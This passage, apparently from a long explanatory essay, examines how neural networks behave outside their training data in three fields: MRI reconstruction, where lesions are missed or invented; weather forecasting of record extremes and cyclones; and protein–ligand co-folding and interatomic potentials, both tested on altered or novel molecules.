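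The theory also rules out some errors. If a network's output fits the measurements to within the noise limit, it can't contain a false detail that the scanner would have registered clearly, meaning one that changes the measurements by more than twice that limit. A program can check the fit without knowing the true image, by computing what the scanner would have measured if the output were correct.

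The researchers tested these ideas on more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, keeping about one eighth of the measurements. They looked for pairs of real scans that could not be distinguished by their measurements, and found none. Even for the pairs with the closest measurements, a standard network's reconstructions showed details that distinguished the two scans. This is mildly good news, but 16,500 slices are a tiny sample of the brains that might be scanned.

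They then made such pairs artificially. They took a detail from one scan, removed the part of it that the scanner would register, and blended the rest into another scan:

- Added or removed blood vessels still looked realistic, as did a swapped ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) and a cyst near the pineal gland. The network's reconstruction showed none of these changes.
- A larger abnormality, labelled only as a "mass", changed a great deal when they removed the part that the scanner registers. No method that fits the measurements could have invented the original mass from that scan.

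If a patient had a real cyst like the artificial one, the network would miss it, and so would any other method biased toward more common anatomy. But the test was harder than most clinical scans. It used one combined signal, which carries less information than the separate signals from several receiver coils, and it skipped more measurements than commercial products usually do.

To compare the bounds with actual errors, the researchers swapped ventricles in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 of the resulting pairs. The larger of the network's two errors on each pair was usually above D/2 but of the same order of magnitude. Because each set contained only two images, the estimate of D was too low to serve as a reliable upper limit. Any estimate from a finite collection has this problem, since an unseen image can only make the feasible set larger. A small estimated D therefore doesn't prove that a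 network is safe, though a large one is still a valid warning.

### What happens in hospitals

Companies already sell such networks for routine use, and the networks typically make scans two to four times faster. Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve Boost* reconstructs images from the scanner's raw data and offers three strengths of noise removal. Siemens advertises a complete knee examination in two minutes "without compromising image resolution".

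Studies of image quality mostly support such products. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of fast and conventional scans from 26 patients without knowing which was which. Networks may also help doctors find disease. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, report a benefit in 47 patients from a network that sharpens the image as well as removing noise. They compared it with another network rather than with a conventional scan.

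A high quality rating doesn't guarantee that an image is correct. The clearest evidence comes from a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost by Hakim and colleagues, which Iagaru and colleagues quote. The quality of the accelerated scans was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and at least as good as that of the standard scan for 95.7% of sequences (the series of images that make up an MRI examination). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Important regions such as the hippocampus and the brainstem were also less clearly outlined.

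The 84.8% figure covers artefacts of any kind, not just invented lesions. Some may come from the shorter scan rather than the network. But two patients' images showed false marks in the temporal lobes that a doctor could have mistaken for disease.

Haller and colleagues (2025), in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, say that lesions added or removed by the software are "probably rare" at the scan speeds recommended for clinical practice, but have been poorly investigated. They asked companies for published studies of their products and received 82 on tools from scanner makers. Of these, 77 rated image quality by eye, but only 18 clearly examined whether small lesions remained visible. 28 did not, and 36 were unclear.

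The theory predicts the most trouble with small lesions, and the few available results fit that prediction. In one study that Haller and colleagues describe, readers missed five of 94 brain metastases on accelerated scans, and were more likely to miss faint ones smaller than 4 millimetres. That study used an unusual scanning protocol, so other products may do better. Haller and colleagues recommend larger studies across several hospitals and manufacturers that specifically check for small lesions and artefacts.

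Until those exist, the best protection is a second measurement. In the two patients with false marks, other sequences from the same examination, including detailed 3D images, showed there was no lesion. A hospital that speeds up every sequence with the same network would weaken that check.

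## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

A weather forecast is easier to check than a reconstructed brain scan, because anyone can compare it with the weather a few days later. By this test, AI weather models have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on average for several years. But rare events have little effect on an average, and people need forecasts most when the weather is unlike anything their area has experienced, as in July 2022, when temperatures in the United Kingdom first reached 40°C.

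In April 2026, a large study concluded that physics-based models were still clearly better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Two October 2026 studies of AI models that give probabilities mostly found the opposite.

### Equations and examples

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how each box changes over a short time. It uses the same equations for record-breaking weather as for any other weather. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its boxes are about 9 km wide and form 137 layers.

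Most AI weather models contain no such equations. Developers train them on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, usually from 1979 onwards. It combines old observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. A typical network takes in the temperature, wind, pressure and other values at about a million points on the globe and outputs the values for six hours later. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error,

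average of (forecast − ERA5 value)².

To make a ten-day forecast, a program feeds the network's output back into it 40 times. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than running a physics-based model, although most AI models still need a physics-based system to work out the starting conditions.

### A model trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can learn about violent storms from weaker ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they retrained the AI model FourCastNet on altered versions of ERA5. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre; lower pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly correspond to Category 3 or above, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5, the top of the scale.

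| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Every moment with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere (also 25%) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Only moments with such cyclones in the western Pacific, or only in the North Atlantic | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin, but worse than with all the data |

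The researchers trained each version five times from different random starts and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm. This gave 255 forecasts per version for Hurricane Lee in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the fully trained version reached Category 5, about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Since all of these forecasts were wrong in the same way, comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error.

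Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem either. The version trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

This network's training data still included very low pressures, from many strong storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy in a different way, and their low pressure is less closely tied to strong winds. Cyclones from another tropical ocean were much more useful. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the fully trained one. In a later summary, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention that other AI models show similar transfer between regions for extreme rainfall.

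The team chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect the same failure in newer models that learn the same way, but did not test any. Real training data do include Category 5 cyclones, so the result mainly applies to storms stronger than any on record.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Forecasting a record for one place is a much milder test, and such records are common enough for statistical analysis. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted a value as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land. One heatwave can account for many of these, because each grid point and time counts separately.

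Over the whole year, three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts for record days were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a value broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They thought probabilistic AI models would probably have the same problem, since they learn from the same data. Sebastian Engelke, a member of the team, said in a press release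 from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why an average stays below the record

A model can produce this pattern without any cap. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and today's weather leaves a 20% chance of 43°C on Thursday and an 80% chance of 37°C. The single number with the smallest expected squared error is the average,

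0.2 × 43 + 0.8 × 37 = 38.2°C.

A forecast of 38.2°C has an expected squared error of 5.8, compared with 28.8 for a forecast of 43°C. A model trained on squared error therefore forecasts 38.2°C, which is below the record, even if its probabilities are exactly right. This forecast is 4.8 degrees too low when 43°C occurs and 1.2 degrees too high otherwise, and these errors average to zero. Anyone who looks only at the record-breaking days sees only the large underestimates.

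The underestimates also grow with the size of the record. If the hotter possibility were 45°C, the forecast would be 38.6°C, 6.4 degrees too low on the record day. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for a given state of knowledge, even an ideal average forecast is too low for outcomes above any threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

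Scoring only the record days also rewards exaggeration, since a forecaster who always says 43°C has no error on those days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues added tests that count false alarms, and a test on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES did better in these tests too.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that HRES and the AI models were forecasting different things. HRES shows one possible course of the weather, which may include a record, while the AI models estimate an average. This explains why the AI forecasts were too mild, but I don't think it fully explains why HRES did better. Suppose a single run showed a record 43°C a fifth of the time and 37°C otherwise, regardless of which then occurred. On days that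 reached 43°C, it would be 6 degrees too low four-fifths of the time, or 4.8 degrees too low on average. A forecast of the average, 38.2°C, would also be 4.8 degrees too low, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

For temperature, part of that advantage came from the data used to check the forecasts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting conditions (the HRES analysis). Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with the same reference data for every model. The table shows typical errors (root mean square) in two-day forecasts of records identified in ERA5.

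| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

The forecasts and the record days are the same in both heat columns, yet HRES goes from worst to best. On wind records, HRES is best either way. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on HRES data, using the HRES analysis as the truth for both models. HRES still did better, so the choice of data isn't the whole explanation.

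An average can still contain useful information about records. In the example, a forecaster could look up earlier days with a forecast of 38.2°C and find that a fifth of them reached 43°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with forecasts from 2020. It used one method to convert every model's single-number forecasts into probabilities. The method requires only that a higher forecast never make high values less likely. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including records. Because the paper fitted the probabilities to the same year it scored, the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how well the method would work on future weather.

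### Forecasts with a range of outcomes

Weather services already deal with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one possible course of the weather. If the record is 40°C and 10 of 50 forecasts exceed it, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%.

Forecasters traditionally make an ensemble by slightly perturbing the starting conditions. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a good weather model must let these small differences grow, whereas an image recognition model should give the same answer after a tiny perturbation. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, made 50-member ensembles this way from FuXi, GraphCast and a third model trained to give single forecasts. They compared two kinds of smooth random noise with two methods that use the weather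 model itself to find the fastest-growing perturbations.

The simple noise worked about as well as the more elaborate methods, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of perturbation. These ensembles came closer to the European Centre's physics-based ensemble and to an AI model trained to give probabilities, but matched neither. Perturbing the input can't fully make up for training that rewards predicting an average. The ensembles predicted extreme temperatures better than extreme rainfall.

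Newer AI models learn to produce the whole range of possible outcomes. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into one possible future state of the atmosphere, and different noise gives a different ensemble member. Google trained WeatherNext 2 directly on a score for probability forecasts. Wessel and colleagues compared both models with the European ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They used the HRES analysis as the truth and counted a record when the temperature exceeded every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

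They scored all cases, not just the records. The Brier score for one case is

(forecast probability of a record − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not, and lower is better. In the example with a 20% chance of a record, always forecasting 20% gives an average score of 0.16. Always forecasting 0% gives 0.20 and always forecasting 100% gives 0.80, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

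| Ensemble | Records above every member | Brier score for records, 3 days ahead, relative to the European ensemble | Records that occurred, relative to the number forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| European ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% better | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% better | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% better | 0.97 |

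So for about two in five records, no member of the uncorrected European ensemble was as hot as the temperature that occurred. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member's forecast, even 12 hours ahead. The statistical correction, similar to what many weather services apply, removed most of these misses but forecast too many records. The AI models missed few records and did not forecast too many, so their probabilities for records were also well calibrated.

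Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles over the same year: WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast, and two called ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They included cold and wind, looked two to ten days ahead on a coarser grid, and used ERA5 as the truth. Their main score adds up the Brier score over every threshold z above the old record r,

∫ᵣ^∞ (forecast probability of exceeding z − outcome for z)² dz,

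so it also measures whether the forecast gets the size of the record right. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the European one by 18% to 34% for heat and by 34% to 41% for cold. At ten days the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

For heat two days ahead, the AI models' advantage grew to between 55% and 62% when the threshold was two local standard deviations above the old record. If the models had a cap, they should have done worst on records broken by such a wide margin. This is limited evidence against a cap, because only 28 cases in the data reached that threshold and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The European ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the European ensemble when scored on the full range of temperatures it forecast.

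The results for extreme cold are more convincing. On the 203 cases at the same depth, WeatherNext 2's average score was 0.38, about half the European ensemble's 0.74.

### Which data count as the truth

The two October studies also show how much the results depend on the reference data. ERA5 comes from an older version of the European Centre's model with a resolution of 31 km, while the HRES analysis comes from a newer version at 9 km. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

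AI models tend to do best when judged against the data they were trained on. Google fine-tuned WeatherNext 2 and the version of GenCast in the table on HRES data. When Wessel and colleagues judged them against ERA5 instead, most of their advantage disappeared, and the European ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the European ensemble in 2020 when judged against ERA5, but not against the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues likewise found that the three models trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage for ordinary heat records when judged against the HRES analysis. With some exceptions, the models regained it for records broken by wider margins.

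Comparing the forecasts with thermometer readings is a fairer test, though both datasets also draw on station measurements. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of heat records were hotter than every member's forecast in the two AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested, compared with 62–63% for the European ensemble. The AI models' Brier scores were 7% to 19% better. The advantage is smaller than in the table above but still clear. All the ensembles missed more records here, probably because a thermometer measures one spot while a forecast covers a grid cell more than 20 km wide.

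These results make a general failure on local records unlikely, at least for heat. However, they cover a single year, and the European Centre has since increased its ensemble's resolution. They also don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid. The training data can therefore contain plenty of similar weather from elsewhere, just as cyclones in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast those in another. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible example, GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits beyond the training data, and suggest more experiments that retrain the models without extreme events.

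### Wind and the structure of cyclones

The case for AI models is weaker for wind. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested beat the European ensemble on wind records by 16% to 19%, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. For winds two standard deviations beyond the old record, forecast ten days ahead, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the European ensemble on both of the study's scores. WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds about five times as often as they occurred.

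For tropical cyclones, the newest models are very good at predicting where a storm will go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensembles on 178 cyclones from all oceans. WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the European ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. However, they also cite an earlier benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble beat several AI ensembles on storm tracks.

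Peak winds were still too weak in both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, while the European ensemble's were within 10% of the HRES analysis on average. The spread of the AI ensembles also did not match their errors. The weak winds may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds and both models' winds remained close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on HRES data.

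Stronger winds did go with lower pressure in the AI forecasts, almost as closely as in the HRES analysis (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88). But a storm can pass this test and still have the wrong internal structure. In a mature cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f is the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. Failure to learn this physics is therefore probably not the main reason that the version trained without strong cyclones failed.

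Other AI models also violate the balance. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a 2026 test of Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on about 200 storms that occurred after their training periods. Both predicted the paths well, and Aurora came fairly close to the intensities in ERA5. But their wind fields violated the balance, especially near the centre, and the inner cores were too large, even though many of the storms looked realistic. Avantika Gori, who worked on the study, notes that forecasters can adjust for a model whose storms are consistently too weak. A misshapen wind field is harder to correct, and estimates of wind damage and storm surge depend on the wind field.

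## Predicting how molecules bind and how atoms move

A chemist can invent an unprecedented molecule and test a network on it immediately, whereas a weather forecaster has to wait for an unprecedented storm. If a change to a molecule has a clear physical consequence, the network's prediction shows whether it has learned that piece of physics. Researchers have run such tests on networks that predict how drugs attach to proteins or the forces between atoms.

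### From a sequence to a bound molecule

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many medicines are small molecules that work by settling into a pocket in that shape. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand, and its exact position in the pocket its pose. They use the pose to see which parts of the ligand they could change to make it bind more tightly, but measuring the pose usually requires growing a crystal and X-raying it. The traditional alternative is docking, in which a program starts from a known protein structure, tries many poses and scores each with an approximate formula for the physical forces.

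Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. The best known are Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 and two similar models, Boltz and Chai-1. The user enters the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. A program finds related proteins in a database and aligns their sequences, because amino acids that change together across species often touch in the folded protein. Using this alignment, the network starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them in many small steps towards a plausible structure. It also gives a confidence score. The models' training data came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

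To check a pose, researchers superimpose the predicted and measured pockets and compute the root-mean-square deviation over the ligand's n atoms,

RMSD = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n),

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i. They usually count a pose as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The threshold is forgiving: if 16 of 20 atoms are off by 0.5 Å and the other four by 3 Å, the RMSD is 1.4 Å, and the pose counts as correct with one end in the wrong place.

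On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When given the location of the binding pocket, it placed 93% correctly, compared with about 60% for a common docking program.

### Pockets that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such accuracy reflects an understanding of physical forces. They took CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, out of roughly 300. They made three versions:

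- All 11 became glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts.
- All 11 became phenylalanine, which has a bulky, water-repelling ring that fills the pocket.
- Each became an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They gave these proteins to AlphaFold3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. Separately, they ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

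| Pocket | Probability that ATP stays bound, in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 | ATP in the pocket, close to the measured pose |
| Glycine | 0.42 | Nearly the same pose |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two left ATP fully in the pocket, two moved it partly |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | ATP still in the pocket, in much the same pose |

Several predictions for the last two pockets had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with a protein–ligand pair that was not, MEK1 and its ligand. Three of the models again placed the ligand in nearly the same pose however the pocket was changed, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein.

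They then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes (proteins with a bound ligand), altering each pocket in the same three ways. Among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the measured pose when the protein was intact, and 42% to 52% still matched it after the alterations. The share that kept the old pose hardly depended on confidence, so a user could not have relied on the score as a warning.

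The glycine pocket result is weak evidence against the models, since the simulation also left ATP bound much of the time. The test is also somewhat unfair because a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind. But the model could have placed the ligand elsewhere on the protein or assigned low confidence to its prediction, and the overlapping atoms are errors however the test is interpreted.

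Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because the database search probably returns the same related proteins after a change of 11 amino acids, so much of the network's input stays the same. The resemblance to related proteins then works like a shortcut, as hospital markers did for X-ray classifiers.

Changes to the ligand gave more mixed results. The researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With one group, no model's prediction changed much. With three, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, while the other two models barely moved it. In another test, the researchers added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which weakens its binding to the protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first group. The researchers count this as the expected response, but their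 own simulation still gave a 0.81 probability of binding after the first group, and this fell to 0.06 only after the second. AlphaFold3's smaller, gradual response was arguably closer to the physics at first but too slow afterwards.

### Accuracy follows similarity to known complexes

Real drug projects rarely fill a pocket with phenylalanine. They do often involve molecules unlike any in the archive, and Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, measured how much this matters. They collected 2,600 complexes published after the training data of AlphaFold3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and a similar model called Protenix ended. For each one they searched the older structures for the closest match, using

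similarity = (share of the pocket that matches) × (overlap of the two ligand poses).

The overlap covers both volume and chemical features. A complex with a 90% pocket match and an overlap of 0.5 has a similarity of 45 out of 100, so a high similarity requires both a similar pocket and a similar pose.

For all four models, accuracy rose with similarity. They usually found the right pocket and modelled it well, but struggled most with unfamiliar poses in familiar pockets. Common molecules such as relatives of ATP were an exception, probably because the archive contains them in many different proteins.

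Two comparisons support the conclusion that the models largely reproduce poses from their training data, though both used information that a drug designer wouldn't have. When the researchers gave a docking program the true shape of the protein, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. When they copied the pose from the most similar older complex and corrected overlaps, the results came quite close to AlphaFold3's where similarity was high, at least by RMSD.

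The trend also explains part of AlphaFold3's high score on the PoseBusters benchmark, since 87% of the complexes in it have a similarity above 50. Boltz-2's training data covered nearly two more years of structures, which made more test cases familiar but did not visibly improve results on the unfamiliar ones. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 with added physical constraints, fixed most of the overlapping atoms and similar faults but did not change the trend.

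### New molecules for a familiar protein

A large test from 2026 seems to contradict this. Chemists working on drugs against Mac1, part of the virus that causes COVID-19, had measured how hundreds of ligands bind to it but had not published the structures. The measurements were good enough to check predictions for 489 of the ligands. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of these correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a docking program that used one fixed protein structure placed 40%. Accuracy did not clearly depend on how much a ligand resembled those in the training data, and AlphaFold3 placed some very dissimilar ones to within 1 Å.

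The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. The Mac1 ligands were new, but up to 326 complexes of the protein with the team's earlier molecules were already public, and most of the new ligands belonged to four chemical families that bind the pocket in similar ways. The Mac1 test compared only the ligands' chemical structures, and Škrinjar and colleagues show that this kind of comparison misses molecules that differ in structure but sit in the same pocket in much the same way. By their measure, many of the Mac1 complexes would probably count as familiar.

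If this is right, accuracy should also fall when the protein is unfamiliar. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of human cell-surface receptors from families absent from its training data. Its top-ranked prediction was correct in 37% of cases, even with a looser threshold of 2.5 Å. It often placed ligands in the receptor's main pocket when they actually bind elsewhere.

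This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The receptors differ from Mac1 in many ways, and accuracy within this set did not clearly follow similarity, which the researchers measured separately for receptor and ligand. The explanation also doesn't easily account for Boltz-2, which did worse than the two older models even though its later training data could have included more Mac1 complexes. A direct test would be to retrain a model without any Mac1 structures, much as Sun and colleagues retrained a weather model without strong cyclones.

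The Mac1 data also contain a distribution shift that the models handled badly. In 20 of the structures, a loop of the protein swings about 8 Å to open the pocket, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these openings. In another 19 cases, the protein's backbone twists. AlphaFold3 predicted four of these twists and wrongly added the twist in eight other cases. It still placed many of the ligands correctly. Getting the ligand right and the protein wrong so often suggests that AlphaFold3 does not model how the two push on each other.

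Predicting the pose of a ligand that binds also doesn't establish whether a molecule binds at all. In tests on three other proteins, with hundreds of candidate molecules each, AlphaFold3's confidence separated real binders from failures with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.61, close to guessing. Docking scores had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.79, and Boltz-2's separate prediction of binding strength had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.84. The comparison isn't neutral because docking had selected the candidates, but AlphaFold3's weak result is consistent with its behaviour on the ruined pockets.

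Confidence is more useful for judging poses in some models. In the receptor test, more than 75% of Boltz-1x's poses were correct when its confidence was above 0.95, and ligands that it forced into the wrong pocket always scored below 0.80. In 84 cases it found the right pocket but the wrong pose. Physics-based programs then produced a correct pose among their top five suggestions in 45 of these. Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells those programs, and someone would still have to pick the right suggestion. Even so, the result suggests that it is sensible to use the network for a quick first structure and a physical calculation to check it.

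### From forces to moving atoms

Co-folding gives a still picture, but atoms never stop moving. To follow them, a molecular dynamics program computes the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny step according to Newton's laws, and repeats this, often millions of times. The forces follow from the energy E of the whole arrangement:

force on atom i = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the atom's position. Each atom feels a push in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. The standard way to compute E is density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics that is too slow for long simulations of many atoms. A neural interatomic potential is a network that learns to reproduce DFT energies and forces at a tiny fraction of the cost. Most add up one energy contribution per atom, which depends on its neighbours within a fixed distance.

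Small force errors can build up because each step starts where the last one ended. A constant error δF on a free atom of mass m moves it off course by

½ (δF/m) t²

after a time t. For a carbon atom and an error of 0.01 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), that is 0.04 Å after a tenth of a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) and 4 Å after a whole one. A stiff chemical bond would hold the same atom to within a thousandth of an ångström. Errors in random directions also largely cancel. The dangerous ones are therefore those that keep pushing the same way where little holds the atoms in place, as in a liquid. Once atoms have drifted into arrangements absent from the training data, the errors can grow further.

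Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, followed this process in a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved metal ions. They started with a potential trained on solid crystals and adapted it in two ways, each using 50 snapshots recomputed with DFT. In the first, all the snapshots came from simulations with the original potential. In the second, they retrained the potential after each stretch of simulation and used the improved version to generate the next snapshots.

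On 22 separate test structures, the two final versions had almost identical force errors, at about 0.19 eV/Å. Their energy errors differed more, at 10.2 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom for the first and 5.8 for the second, compared with 21.2 for the original. In simulation, the approach that used only the original potential's snapshots produced chemical reactions that don't exist, while repeated retraining gave stable motion. The study covers only one liquid and a small test set, but it shows that two potentials can have nearly the same error on the usual force test and behave very differently in simulation.

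### Potentials that are too soft

Some errors consistently go in the same direction. In 2025 Deng and colleagues found that widely used potentials systematically underestimated energies and forces when atoms were far from their resting positions. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, trace this "softening" to training data that consisted mainly of structures near equilibrium. With few examples of atoms far from equilibrium, the networks learned energies that rise too slowly as atoms are displaced.

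Softening matters most for rare events, such as an atom hopping to a new site in a crystal. The rate of such hops is roughly proportional to

e^(−barrier / kT),

where kT, the typical thermal energy, is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. If a potential makes the barrier 0.1 eV too low, the hops happen nearly 50 times too often.

Creed and colleagues credit a newer dataset, OMat24, with solving the problem by including many distorted, high-energy structures. Stiffness results mostly support this. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) found that three older potentials typically predicted a resistance to shear of 0.48, 0.71 and 0.73 times the DFT value, whereas four newer ones were within 3% of it. One of those four, MACE-MPA, had not trained on OMat24, so OMat24's distorted structures are not the only remedy, at least for the small deformations that stiffness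 measures.

To save time, some networks predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. These forces are not guaranteed to conserve energy, and Creed and colleagues warn that this can destabilise long simulations.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Chemistry is modular, since a few kinds of atomic group recur in millions of molecules. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, tested whether networks can exploit this. They trained potentials on small carbon-chain molecules and tested them on others built from the same parts:

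- longer chains (trained on two to six carbon atoms, tested on seven to 13)
- a carboxylic acid group, after training on the alcohol and aldehyde groups that resemble its two halves
- the reverse, alcohols and aldehydes after training on carboxylic acids
- two acid groups on one molecule, after training on one
- an acid group at one end and an amine group at the other, after training on molecules with two of either.

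Most potentials performed well on longer chains. On the other tasks, errors were often at least ten times as large as on new snapshots of the training molecules. For the combined acid group, the best potential trained from scratch had force errors more than ten times as large and energy errors more than 100 times as large. The mistakes were concentrated on the new group, and predictions for the rest of the chain were fine. The predicted forces were wrong mostly in strength and less in direction.

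Pretraining on millions of structures helped foundation models surprisingly little. After fine-tuning on each task, they did not consistently beat potentials trained from scratch. One of them, MACE-MP-0, shows part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, its errors on a training molecule and a test molecule were similar. Fine-tuning greatly reduced its error on the training molecule but barely changed its error on the test molecule. The large ratio between the two errors therefore came from improvement on the training molecule, not from worse performance on new molecules.

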